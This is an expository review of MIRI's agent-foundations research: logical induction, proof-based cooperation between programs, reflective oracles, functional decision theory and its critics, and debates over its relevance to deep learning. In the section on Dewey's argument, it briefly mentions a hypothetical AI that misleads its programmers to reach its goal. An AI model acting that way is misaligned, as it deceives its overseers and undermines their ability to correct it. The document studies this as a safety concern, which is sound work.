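The theorems are a good answer to a different doubt, about whether the properties people wanted in such a reasoner were compatible. Sawin and Demski had shown that some of them were not. Logical induction shows that a single program can develop coherent beliefs, anticipate proofs, fall back on frequencies when it has nothing better, and have beliefs about its own beliefs without paradox. Even if nobody ever runs the program, later researchers can learn from this result which goals they need not abandon.

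A guarantee in the limit does not help someone who has an hour of computing time and one question to settle. The proof about theorems rules out a general formula for how long to wait, but not guarantees about narrower classes of sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues suggested studying how a logical inductor's running time trades off against the speed at which its prices converge. A bound on that trade-off, even for a modest class of sentences, would begin to answer the reviewer's objection.

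## Does cooperation by proof survive limits on computation?

Nobody can say in general how long a logical inductor's prices take to become accurate. MIRI's researchers made more progress with limited computation on how two programs can cooperate by finding proofs about each other. Their first result assumed an unlimited search for proofs, but in 2016 Andrew Critch proved a version for programs that search only for proofs up to a fixed length.

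The game is a prisoner's dilemma in which two players each submit a program. Each program reads the other's source code and then cooperates or defects. Suppose each player gets 2 if both programs cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one program defects, its owner gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. The game is played only once, so neither program can reward or punish the other later.

### Cooperating only with a copy

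R. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 each described a program that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If your opponent has submitted this program, you get 2 by submitting it too and at most 1 by submitting anything else, so two copies of it are stable. Moshe Tennenholtz found the same solution in 2004 and called such a stable pair a program equilibrium.

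In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues named the program CliqueBot and thought its cooperation was too brittle, because two CliqueBots defect against each other if their code differs by a single space. A list of approved opponents would help only with programs someone had thought of in advance. A program could instead run its opponent's code to see what it does, but two programs that simulate each other this way would never finish.

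### Why two FairBots cooperate

Barasz and colleagues studied a program they called FairBot, which cooperates if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. When two FairBots meet, mutual cooperation and mutual defection seem equally consistent. Vladimir Slepnev showed in an unpublished draft that they cooperate.

Take two FairBots whose code is different. Let A be the sentence "the first cooperates with the second", and B the sentence "the second cooperates with the first".

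1. The first program cooperates if there is a proof of B. PA can establish this from the code, so it proves □B → A. In the same way, it proves □A → B.
2. PA therefore proves that if □A and □B, then A and B.
3. A proof of "A and B" also provides a proof of each part. So PA proves that if □(A and B), then □A and □B.
4. Steps 2 and 3 together give □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".
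6. Each program finds a proof that the other will cooperate, so both cooperate.

Mutual defection would require both searches to fail, and step 5 shows that they succeed. The two programs can be in different languages and even use different axioms, as long as both axiom systems include enough arithmetic for this argument. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) still uses Löb's theorem to show that two FairBots are in equilibrium.

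### Unconditional defectors and cooperators

DefectBot always defects, so PA cannot prove that it will cooperate without proving something false. FairBot therefore defects too and gets 1. For the same reason, FairBot never gets 0 against any opponent. Barasz and colleagues call such a program unexploitable.

CooperateBot always cooperates, which is easy to prove, so FairBot cooperates with it and gets 2 when it could have had 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues considered this a mistake. They gave the deliberately silly example of a cold virus that could mutate and put you in hospital but almost certainly won't. You can describe this as a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus cooperates by not mutating, but nobody would cooperate in return by infecting their friends.

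Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if PA proves that the opponent will cooperate with it and a slightly stronger theory proves that the opponent would defect against DefectBot. CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it.

FairBot defects against DefectBot because Peano arithmetic (PA) has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Proving that FairBot defects requires assuming that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, PA cannot prove its own consistency, so the proof uses a stronger theory, which is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent.

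The table gives each program's payoff. A "rewritten copy" does the same thing with different code.

| Program | Against DefectBot | Against CooperateBot | Against an exact copy | Against a rewritten copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| FairBot | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

### When the search has to stop

FairBot's search never ends if no proof exists, so FairBot as described is not usable in practice. A usable version would search proofs of up to k characters and defect if it found none. Löb's theorem does not directly apply to this version, because the theorem is about whether a proof of any length exists, and each step in its own proof lengthens the proofs involved. Each program needs a proof of at most k characters about what the other program's search, which has the same limit, will find. If the only way to prove this were to write out the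 other search, the proof would be far longer than k characters and both programs would defect.

Barasz and colleagues wrote that logicians already knew bounded versions of Löb's theorem. They added, without proving it, that with the right parameters all their own theorems would hold for programs with limited computation. In the blog post *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Critch recalled that several people had told him they expected this to work. He had never seen a satisfactory proof and was "a little suspicious", because results that nobody has written up are sometimes false.

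#### Critch's theorem

Critch's preprint, *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, deals with a whole family of statements p(k), one for each number k. For example, p(k) could be "FairBot with limit k cooperates with its copy". The theorem has two other parameters:

- f(k) is the greatest length of proof, in characters, that the search for p(k) covers.
- E(n) measures the cost of reasoning about proofs. If a sentence has a proof of n characters, PA can prove that it has one in E(n) characters.

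Suppose PA proves, for every k, that if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. Suppose also that, for every constant c, f(k) eventually exceeds E(c × log k). Then PA proves p(k) for every k beyond some threshold.

The logarithm appears because it is roughly the number of digits in k. The argument uses a limit g(k) that outgrows every multiple of log k but keeps E(g(k)) well below f(k). Here, a proof is short if it has at most g(k) characters, and findable if it has at most f(k).

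1. By the diagonal lemma, there is a formula B(k) that PA proves equivalent to "if B(k) has a short proof, then p(k)".
2. Suppose B(k) has a short proof. PA can prove that it has one in about E(g(k)) characters. Together with the short proof itself, this gives a proof of p(k), which is findable if k is large.
3. So if B(k) has a short proof, p(k) has a findable one, and by the theorem's assumption p(k) is true. This is exactly what B(k) states, so PA proves B(k) for all large k.
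4. PA needs only one general proof for step 3. To get the proof for a particular k, we just fill in its digits, so the length grows only in proportion to log k. For large enough k, B(k) therefore has a short proof.
5. By step 3, p(k) is true.

The programs can therefore use a general argument that is much shorter than the searches it describes, instead of writing out each other's searches.

Some invented numbers show where a threshold might come from. Suppose the general argument needs 1,000 characters for each digit of k, and E squares the length. If k is a million, which has seven digits, the argument is 7,000 characters long and E is 49 million, which is over the limit of k. If k is a billion, E is 100 million, which is within the limit. But if E doubled with every extra character, a limit of k would not be enough, and f(k) would have to outgrow every power of k.

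#### What the cooperation result covers

With f(k) = k and a modest E, the theorem implies that two copies of FairBot cooperate once their limit is large enough. Critch's second theorem extends this to programs with different code and different limits. Each program must cooperate whenever it finds a proof that its opponent will, and must search further when the opponent's code is longer. Any two such programs cooperate if both limits are above some threshold.

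A limit on computation that is too low does not make FairBot exploitable. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, point out that FairBot still cooperates only when it has a proof that its opponent will. The only harm is that it may miss some chances to cooperate.

They also describe a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. If it can only consider proofs of up to ten characters, it cooperates even with DefectBot, because the proof that DefectBot defects is longer than that. Two copies with a high limit defect against each other, even though they seem certain to cooperate. The reasoning is the same as for FairBot with the two moves exchanged. In both cases, Löb's theorem leads the copies to make the move that requires a proof.

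Soares cited Critch's work as showing that "realistic non-identical agents" can cooperate without being exploitable. "Realistic" is too strong, because the theorem limits the length of a proof and not the time it takes to find one. With 100 symbols, there are 10²⁰⁰ strings of 100 characters, too many to check one by one. Critch and colleagues expected the results to carry over to real verification software, which uses rules of thumb to guide its search.

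The general claim from 2014 also remained unproved. Critch and colleagues wrote in 2022 that it was unclear whether existing logic was enough to give bounded versions of all the programs in this family, which includes PrudentBot. Cooperation between FairBots survives a limit on proof length, but this result does not establish the rest of the 2014 theory for bounded programs.

### From preprint to journal

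Critch posted the preprint in February 2016 and had revised it four times by August. In July, Stevens objected in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem* (2016) that Critch's result might be useless in practice. The axioms of PA also hold in "non-standard" number systems, which contain extra numbers larger than all the ordinary ones. Stevens worried that the threshold might be one of these, in which case no real program could reach it. He credited the objection to Miëtek Bak, who had attended MIRI's workshop on self-reference that April.

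The objection seems mistaken. The theorem, stated from outside PA, is that there is an ordinary number, the threshold, for which PA proves the result, not merely that PA proves some threshold exists. The threshold could still be impractically large.

The *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, a leading journal in the field, published the work online in April 2019 as *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion* (Critch 2019). The main results were still a bounded Löb's theorem and a theorem about cooperation, but the presentation had changed. The preprint's abstract began with what Löb's and Gödel's theorems predict about self-referential systems with unlimited resources. It contrasted these with real systems, which have limited memory and speed, and included a claim of "powerful implications" for game theory. The published version begins with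 the two main results. Critch gives theorem provers and verification software as applications of the bounded Löb's theorem, and writes that the cooperation theorem "illustrates" an advantage over the usual equilibria.

In the journal version, Critch cites works on logic, the lengths of proofs and program equilibrium, but none on AI safety. They include George Boolos's textbook on provability logic and a 1986 paper by Pavel Pudlák on the lengths of consistency proofs. The reports on the paper are not public, so we cannot tell which changes the referees asked for. The editors of a good logic journal thought the theorems worth publishing, but their decision is little evidence of the theorems' value for AI safety.

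### Reflective oracles

FairBot's method is meant for games in which a player can settle on one definite move. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins a dollar if they differ. If both players are deterministic programs that can predict each other perfectly, whichever one is about to lose will switch, so no pair of moves is stable. The game theorist Ken Binmore pointed out in 1987 that a machine cannot both predict its opponents perfectly and take part in the game.

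Game theorists usually solve Matching Pennies by letting players choose at random. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, wanted to do this without treating players as special objects outside the world. They gave programs access to an imaginary device that answers questions such as "does this program output 1 with probability greater than p?", where the program may itself use the device. The device must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If it is exactly p, the device may answer at random.

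Letting the device answer at random avoids the liar paradox. Suppose a program queries the device about whether the program itself outputs 1 with probability greater than ½, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the device answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, and in that case either answer is allowed. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that one device can handle all such questions at once, using a generalisation of the fixed-point theorem behind Christiano's probabilities.

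In Matching Pennies, let x be the probability that the first player chooses heads, and y the probability that the second does.

1. The first player does better with heads if y is above ½. So it asks whether a program that outputs 1 with probability y does so with probability greater than ½, and chooses heads if the answer is yes.
2. The second player does better with heads if x is below ½. It asks the same question about a program that outputs 1 with probability 1 − x.
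3. If y were above ½, the first player would always choose heads, so the second would always choose tails and y would be 0. If y were below ½, the first would always choose tails, so the second would always choose heads and y would be 1.
4. So y must be ½, and the same reasoning shows that x is ½. The device has to answer both questions at random, with equal chances of yes and no.

Fallenstein and colleagues proved that when players in a game consult a reflective oracle, they are in a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle answers their questions correctly. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is always better against a fixed opponent, so both players defect, which is the game's only Nash equilibrium. Reflective oracles therefore explain ordinary game theory but do not reproduce FairBot's cooperation.

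The paper appeared at the 2015 conference on Logic, Rationality and Interaction, where the audience included academic logicians.

### A grain of truth

Game theorists had another use for players who can reason about players like themselves. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players in a repeated game can learn to play something close to a Nash equilibrium. Each player must choose the best response to its beliefs, and those beliefs must give some probability to what the others actually do, a condition called a grain of truth. The theorem was attractive because it explained how players could reach an equilibrium, whereas the usual theory assumed they were already in one.

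Large sets of strategies that meet this condition are hard to find. Leike and colleagues give an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a set in which each strategy cooperates until a certain round, or until the opponent defects, and then defects for ever. If you believe your opponent is using one of these strategies, your best response is to cooperate until you expect a defection soon enough, and then defect. That response is also in the set, so two players who believe this about each other can both be right.

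If we add Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, the best response may no longer be in the set. The set of all strategies that a computer can carry out has a similar problem, because a computer generally cannot find the best response to all of them. John Nachbar had proved, as had Dean Foster and Peyton Young, that several desirable properties of such sets were incompatible.

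Leike and colleagues used the set of all strategies that a program with a reflective oracle can carry out, which includes every computable strategy. A program can find a best response by querying the oracle about which action is better, so the best response is also in the set. They also showed that a computer can eventually approximate a suitable oracle to any desired accuracy, although nobody can tell when it has done so.

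Players whose beliefs contain a grain of truth may still not come close to a Nash equilibrium if they don't know the rules of their world. A player who thinks an action might cause permanent harm may never try it and so never learn that it is safe. Leike and colleagues addressed this with Thompson sampling, in which a player picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. Players who do this eventually come close to an equilibrium.

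*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) also uses reflective oracles to construct a set of strategies that meets Kalai and Lehrer's requirements. It assumes that all the players use the same oracle, which it concedes is hard to justify.

The assumption that players share an oracle matters a lot because it determines which equilibrium they reach. Suppose two drivers approach each other and each must choose a side of the road. Both keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right. For each equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that produces it, so drivers who share an oracle have in effect already agreed which side to use.

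### Too many equilibria and too much transparency

Game theorists had also raised the problem of too many equilibria for programs that read each other's code. In 2010, Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai and colleagues proved a "folk theorem", showing roughly that players who can make such commitments can sustain any outcome that gives each at least what they could secure alone. In the prisoner's dilemma above, this includes an arrangement that gives one player 2.5 on average and the other 1. Two DefectBots are also in equilibrium, since neither player gains by submitting a different program.

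FairBot shows that cooperation can be stable even when the programs' code differs, but not that people would choose to submit FairBot. Barasz and colleagues acknowledged that programs like theirs turn games with several reasonable outcomes into bargaining problems and do not help solve them. They expected more difficulty with three players, who might have to agree on how to divide a prize.

No program does best against every opponent, either. Luca Anderlini and David Canning obtained related impossibility results in the early 1990s. Barasz and colleagues illustrated the problem with TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that it can prove would cooperate with DefectBot, so FairBot and PrudentBot both do badly against it. They thought nobody was likely to meet a TrollBot in practice, but they had no precise definition of "best" that would exclude such opponents.

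A further objection came from Caspar Oesterheld, who argued that programs can cooperate with less computation by simulating each other, if they are designed so that the simulations eventually stop. Critch and colleagues replied that proof can be more efficient if the programs first test the hypotheses most likely to resolve the circular reasoning. Some earlier reviewers of their paper had thought that results of this kind required a special programming language, but Critch and colleagues answered that proofs can be about programs in any language.

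Reading the code is a harder problem in practice, because a player has to know that the code it sees is the code its opponent will run. Barasz and colleagues called perfectly reliable exchange of code artificial. When they asked whether their results meant that intelligent, rational agents would cooperate in one-shot dilemmas, they answered "no, not yet". They thought governments and companies resembled their programs more than individual people did, but that applying the results even to those organisations would not be straightforward.

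Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass studied players who are only partly transparent to each other. Critch and colleagues accepted that this described human institutions better. But Halpern and Pass assumed that the players all know one another to be rational, and Critch and colleagues doubted that this held for present-day institutions or software.

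## How philosophers judged the decision theory

Programs such as FairBot can cooperate with their copies in the prisoner's dilemma, but MIRI also wanted a general rule of rational choice. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed one in *Functional Decision Theory*. An agent that follows it treats its choice as the output of a fixed procedure, which may also be running in a copy of the agent or in the mind of someone predicting it. The agent chooses the output that would have the best results, counting the effects everywhere the procedure runs. It cooperates with a copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma because the copy will make the same choice.

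Philosophers already had two main decision theories. Causal decision theory recommends the act that would cause the best results. Evidential decision theory recommends the act you would be happiest to learn you had chosen.

### The two boxes

The usual test is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000, and box B is opaque. Before leaving, a predictor who is right 99% of the time put $1,000,000 in B if she expected you to take only B, and nothing if she expected you to take both.

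A causal decision theorist treats the contents of B as settled, so taking both boxes is worth exactly $1,000 more, whatever the chance that B is full. For an evidential decision theorist, taking only B is a sign that it is full, so it is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000. A functional decision theorist gets the same two figures for a different reason. The predictor has in effect worked through the theorist's own decision procedure, so her prediction would have changed with its output.

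If B is transparent too, functional decision theory differs from both its rivals. The predictor now fills B only if she expects you to leave A behind when you see that both boxes are full. If you then see that both are full, you should take both under the causal and evidential theories, since $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. Under functional decision theory you should still leave A, because the theory compares the two possible outputs of your decision procedure as if you had not yet looked. If you leave A whenever both boxes are full, B will be full 99% of the time, and you can take the $1,000 in A when B is empty, for an average of $990,010. If you take both, B will be full only 1% of the time, and you will average $11,000.

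### A rejection and an acceptance

Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who works on decision theory, refereed the paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions and resubmission. The paper had already gone through one revision, and the editors rejected it. Schwarz published much of his report as *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018).

Schwarz thought the paper made a significant point but was unclear, did not support its main claims with coherent arguments and neglected earlier work. He named two similar proposals that it did not mention, Justin Fisher's "disposition-based" theory and David Gauthier's book *Morals by Agreement*. The public version cites neither, though it does cite a later article by Gauthier. He also found its criticisms of the rival theories largely unoriginal, superficial or mistaken. Even so, he thought that a few more rounds of revision would probably have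 made it publishable, and he denied that the journal had rejected it because the authors were outsiders.

The *Journal of Philosophy*, one of the field's leading journals, published a related paper, *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020), in May 2020. Ben Levinstein, a philosopher, had attended MIRI's workshops. An anonymised manuscript of the paper refers to "fatal counterexamples" to both standard theories, while the published abstract has only "counterexamples".

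One of the new cases is Death on Olympus. Death, who predicts people perfectly, tells you that he is coming for you tomorrow. He has already chosen where he will look, and if you are somewhere else, you live forever, which you value at $1,000. You can stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo for free, or you can pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If you die there, you get a conversation with the gods worth $1,501 to you.

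Olympus is a worse place to be than Damascus or Aleppo wherever Death is, so causal decision theory rules it out. But Death will be wherever you go, so you end up with nothing in Damascus or Aleppo and $500 on Olympus. Functional decision theory therefore recommends going to Olympus.

Evidential decision theory recommends the same choice, so Levinstein and Soares use another case against it. An honest predictor sends you a letter asking for $1,000. She sends it only if exactly one of two things is true: your house has no termites and you will pay, or it has termites and you won't. Paying is then a sure sign that you have no termites, so evidential decision theory recommends paying. The other two theories recommend keeping your money, since paying has no effect on whether you have termites.

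### Supposing the impossible

To compare its options, a functional decision theorist has to ask what would happen if its procedure gave a different output. But a fixed procedure with fixed inputs can give only one output, just as a calculator adding 6,288 and 1,048 can give only 7,336. Philosophers call the supposition that it gave a different one a counterpossible. Yudkowsky and Soares said that the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossibles was their theory's "main drawback" compared with causal decision theory.

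Schwarz explained that this is serious because anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. Mathematicians accept whatever follows when they suppose something false in a proof by contradiction. If we reason in the same way about a recommendation the theory does not make, we must conclude that box B would be empty and would also contain a million dollars and a round square. Probabilities do not easily solve the problem, because a coherent reasoner who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic is also certain of what the procedure outputs, and cannot coherently suppose that it outputs something else.

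In the 2017 paper, Yudkowsky and Soares called the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. They argued that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though its falsehood may be impossible. For their own calculations, Yudkowsky and Soares assumed that the agent has an accurate diagram of everything that depends on the procedure's output.

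The comparison with mathematicians works only for someone who does not yet know the answer. The agent in their main example is almost certain what its procedure recommends, but must still suppose that it recommends something else. The diagram would solve this problem, but they did not know how an agent could construct such a diagram, and called this perhaps the largest open problem for the theory.

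Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, offers a better answer, although he is a causal decision theorist himself. "If my procedure gave another output" can refer to one particular mathematical function, whose outputs could not have been different, or to whichever procedure the agent uses, which could have been a different one. The second reading involves nothing impossible, and Kocurek argues that it still gives the answers that supporters of functional decision theory want in Newcomb's problem and similar cases. It also suits most people, who don't know exactly how they make decisions.

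The second reading does not help an agent that knows its own program and is sure it would be running that program whatever the output. Kocurek points out that the artificial agents for which the theory was first developed might be in this position. For them, he suggests treating an impossible supposition as a change in what the words mean. This keeps the probabilities coherent, but someone still has to decide which changes of meaning are reasonable. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) also concludes that the theory needs something like a formal account of logical causality.

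### Which predictions count

The agent also has to know which other events depend on its procedure. William MacAskill, a philosopher at Oxford, raised this problem in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), an informal note posted online. A predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. She does not run anything like your procedure, so the theory seems to treat her success as a mere correlation and recommend taking both boxes. MacAskill thought most ways of predicting people were like this. If so, the theory would usually recommend taking both boxes, although the appeal of taking one was a large part of its motivation.

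Levinstein and Soares accept this result for a predictor who relies on eye colour. Their answer is consistent, but *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) describes an odd consequence. Suppose one predictor tests you for a gene and another simulates you, and the two always make the same prediction. Under the theory, you should take both boxes if the first predictor filled them and one if the second did, even though the contents would be the same. A defender can say that only the simulation depends on how you decide, but the critics complain that nobody has defined this kind of dependence.

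MacAskill doubted that anyone could define what it means for two machines to run the same procedure. He imagined a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours does not. The two calculators compute different things if the sign means the same on both, but the same thing if the sign marks positive numbers on the foreign one. He concluded that the answer depends on how we choose to interpret the machines.

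Abram Demski replied in the comments that MIRI had meant "functional decision theory" as an umbrella term for several related theories, so some of the vagueness was deliberate. He added that other decision theories had similar trouble with agents that are computer programs. Such a term can be useful in research, but it is hard to show that a theory is better than its rivals when some of its recommendations are undefined.

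### Taking the box with the bomb

MacAskill's best-known case does not depend on this vagueness. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death if you take it, and Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated you and put the bomb in Left only if she expected you to take Right. She left a note saying she expected you to take Right. She makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions, and nobody will ever predict your behaviour again.

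Under functional decision theory, you should take Left. If your procedure had that output, the simulation would almost certainly have had it too, there would have been no bomb, and you would have saved $100. But you can see the bomb, and MacAskill thought any acceptable theory should respect his principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, which is that if you know for certain what each option will bring, you should take the best one.

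Demski answered that a decision problem should include an account of how people get into it. He would judge a policy by the probabilities that held before the agent observed anything. Always taking Right costs $100. Always taking Left leads to a horrible death in one of every 10²⁴ cases on average, so it is the better policy unless you think that death is worse than losing $10²⁶.

MacAskill objected that the 2017 paper did not mention this standard, and that the standard seemed to give silly advice. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but, after trying both kinds, you prefer hummus. By your earlier expectations, you should choose avocado. Demski replied that the best policy, even by those expectations, is to choose whichever you turn out to like. He was right about the sandwiches, and his standard is clearer than anything in the paper, but it does not explain why someone looking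 at a bomb should care about the odds before the prediction.

Yudkowsky and Soares had given a reason in their discussion of transparent boxes. They argued that followers of the rival theories would gladly bind themselves in advance to leave A behind, and that if it is rational to bind yourself to do something, it is also rational to act as if you had. They applied the same reasoning to a blackmailer who demands $1,000 to prevent $1,000,000 of damage and threatens only people she expects to pay. If she wrongly expects payment 0.09% of the time, a policy of refusing costs $900 on average, less than the $1,000 she demands. They would therefore refuse even after receiving the threat.

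Schwarz called such recommendations "insane". He thought you should pay a blackmailer one dollar if that lets you escape ruin, even though a different sort of person would not have received the threat. He admitted that neither side could prove its judgement from neutral premises.

### Who does better?

Supporters of functional decision theory argued that it gets better results, because people who take only box B tend to get rich. Schwarz replied that this depends on whom you compare. If two people both see that box B is full, the one who takes both boxes leaves with $1,000 more than the one who takes only B. The same is true if they both see that it is empty. Functional decision theorists do better only if we also count how often people see a full box.

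Schwarz accepted that an engineer designing an agent should take this into account, but argued that the best design would then depend on the agent's surroundings. If somebody punishes agents that follow functional decision theory, it would be unwise to build such an agent. Yudkowsky and Soares excluded such cases as unfair, because they held that outcomes in a fair problem should depend only on what agents do, not on how they decide. They acknowledged that they had no formal definition of fairness.

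Schwarz also described a case with no such punishment. A man is sure that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If following the theory meant not having children, he would probably never have been born, so under the theory he should have them. He is then miserable for no gain, since he already exists.

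Both critics thought causal decision theory could keep what was attractive about the new theory. MacAskill separated the question of which act is right from that of what sort of person to be, so that defecting can be the right act in a prisoner's dilemma even if it is better to be someone who cooperates. Schwarz would build an agent that follows causal decision theory but cares about other people, or is too proud to give in to blackmail. MacAskill expected that the right way to program an AI would be much messier than any of the three theories, because it would depend on the AI's surroundings and computing power.

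### A different kind of disagreement

The 2016 reviewers of MIRI's logic papers could estimate how long a result would take to reproduce, and one found gaps in a proof that the authors then repaired. The philosophers had no comparable theorem to check. Everyone could agree on how much money was in the boxes and still disagree about what "doing better" meant, or whether an absurd recommendation refutes a theory.

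The closest thing to a mathematical dispute concerned a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce, which derives the rule of maximising expected utility from simpler conditions on preferences and beliefs. Yudkowsky and Soares said that the theorem applied to their theory as well as to causal decision theory. Schwarz doubted this, partly because the theorem requires you to be certain that you do something once you suppose that you will do it. In the blackmail case, supposing that the theory recommends refusing makes it likely that no threat arrives, so there is probably nothing to refuse.

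Academics have discussed the theory but rarely accepted it. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) uses it to treat agents as part of the world they reason about. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) calls it an interesting alternative, but describes a realistic Newcomb problem in which the argument from riches would count against it as much as against causal decision theory. The 2026 critique that compares the gene test with the simulation says that no academic decision theorist accepts the theory. Its author first counted one, Levinstein, then corrected the number to zero.

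## Whether the theory bears on learned systems, and why priorities moved

The academic reviewers and philosophers mostly judged whether MIRI's work was good mathematics or a good theory of choice. Open Philanthropy also needed to know whether the work would help with the AI systems that companies were going to build. By 2016 those systems seemed increasingly likely to come from deep learning, in which nobody writes down rules for reasoning. Developers start with a neural network, a program with a huge number of adjustable settings, and use a procedure called gradient descent to change the settings little by little to improve the outputs. The resulting system can work well even if its developers don't understand how it works.

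Open Philanthropy's technical advisers generally did not think that solving MIRI's research problems would be crucial for making advanced AI safe. According to Open Philanthropy, they strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led within 20 years to transformative AI, which roughly means AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. MIRI's premise, in *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, was that designing a safe system requires some theory that designing an unsafe one does not. If so, the success of deep learning would not make the theory unnecessary.

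### Dewey's argument

Daniel Dewey gave the fullest version of the objection in 2017, when he led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety. He agreed with MIRI about a good deal. He thought AIXI, Solomonoff induction and causal decision theory were unsatisfying accounts of how an AI system should reason, mostly for MIRI's reasons. He also thought that some design mistakes could be catastrophic, and that people should be very worried about an advanced system unless they could describe what it was doing well enough to be confident in it. But he doubted that agent foundations would provide that description:

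1. MIRI wanted a complete description of good reasoning, based on axioms. The nearest existing examples, AIXI and Solomonoff induction, did not seem to have helped anyone design a real AI system or explain and fix its faults. If such descriptions were going to help with advanced AI, some of them should already have been useful.
2. A finished theory might be too expensive to approximate, or its concepts might not fit the systems people built. One could perhaps describe a neural network that predicts its next input as a rough version of Solomonoff induction, but this might not help anyone understand how the network could fail. Dewey gave the theory about a 25% chance of applying to early advanced systems.
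3. Few AI researchers supported the work, even among those who had thought hard about the risks. Dewey put the chance that a mature theory would be a significant help at about 20%, supposing that people did little other safety research.
4. In fact people would do other research. Dewey thought the most promising kind was to train AI systems to reason in ways that match human examples or win human approval, and to consult people when a situation is unfamiliar. If that worked, MIRI's theory would have little to add. His final estimate was about 10%.

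A 10% chance was enough for him to want the work to continue, since few other funders were likely to pay for it. He thought MIRI was about the right size to find out whether he was wrong.

Dewey saw a reason not to rely too heavily on the third step. He believed that MIRI's decision theory was a significant advance that philosophers had mostly failed to take up, so experts could overlook good work from outside their field. But he based this on conversations with very few philosophers and on not having seen good objections. Schwarz and MacAskill published objections over the next two years, which makes his example less convincing than it was in 2017.

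Soares replied that small decisions early in a design can make a system very hard to fix later. He gave the example of the programming language C, whose designers decided in the early 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of recording its length. That choice still causes security holes. He also pointed out that machine learning researchers use Bayesian probability to justify their methods, and he expected a good theory of logical uncertainty to be useful in a similar way.

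Dewey asked which failures the theory would prevent. Soares described several that MIRI had in mind, such as a system that misleads its programmers because their false beliefs help it reach its goal. But he expected the theory to help with many failures at once by improving people's general understanding of AI, and did not expect each problem in the agenda to correspond to one kind of failure. Basic research may work this way, but his claim is hard to test because no particular failure in a real system would count for or against it.

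One reader suggested a more modest use for the theory, comparing it to temporal logic. When several processes share data, programmers can use temporal logic to state requirements such as "a process that asks for a file will eventually get it". They still have to write the software, and the logic doesn't cover its speed or appearance, but it helps them avoid one kind of mistake. MIRI's theory might likewise help with one part of an AI system. The comparison suits the HOL work, which is about software that people can inspect. It's less clear how it would apply to a neural network, whose reasoning nobody has written out as code.

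Dewey's preferred alternative was largely untested too. Wei Dai, who had attended MIRI's workshops, objected that Christiano's proposals for learning from people might look more promising only because they had received less criticism. Christiano answered that his proposals were easier to criticise because he was already turning them into code. He added that the two approaches shared some difficulties. For example, neither had a way to ensure that a predictor that does well on familiar cases won't fail badly on new ones.

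### Self-improvement without self-trust

Christiano had a separate argument about the problem that had led MIRI to Löb's theorem. In *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, an essay on Arbital, a website that hosted explanations of technical ideas, he imagines an AI system that shares our values and estimates things as well as we do. To decide whether to build a successor, the system has to estimate how good the results would be, just as it would estimate any other quantity. If its estimates are not predictably too high or too low, it will give the successor the right weight in its plans without having to prove that everything the successor believes is true.

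He argued that people trust themselves to the extent that they have seen their own judgement turn out well, not because of an axiom. An AI system could treat its own conclusions, or its successor's, like the opinion of a wise colleague, as strong evidence, which new facts can still outweigh.

Yudkowsky had worried that small risks would add up over a thousand self-modifications, but Christiano expected at most tens of important changes. Ten improvements of 30% each would make a system more than 13 times as productive, by which point it would have made the earlier design work obsolete. At Yudkowsky's risk of 1 in 1,000 per change, the system's goals would have a 99% chance of surviving all ten.

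Developers could hold small changes until there were enough to test together. If they waited until the changes added up to a 30% improvement, they would always be working at 77% or more of the speed they could have had. A bundle of changes may be riskier than any one of them, but Christiano replied that related changes tend to fail together, so the bundle is much less risky than it would be if each could fail independently.

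Another worry was that designers might leave out a valid way of reasoning, which the first AI and every successor would then treat as a mistake. Christiano thought that a system trying to make accurate predictions would adopt any way of reasoning that produced them, including the laws of arithmetic.

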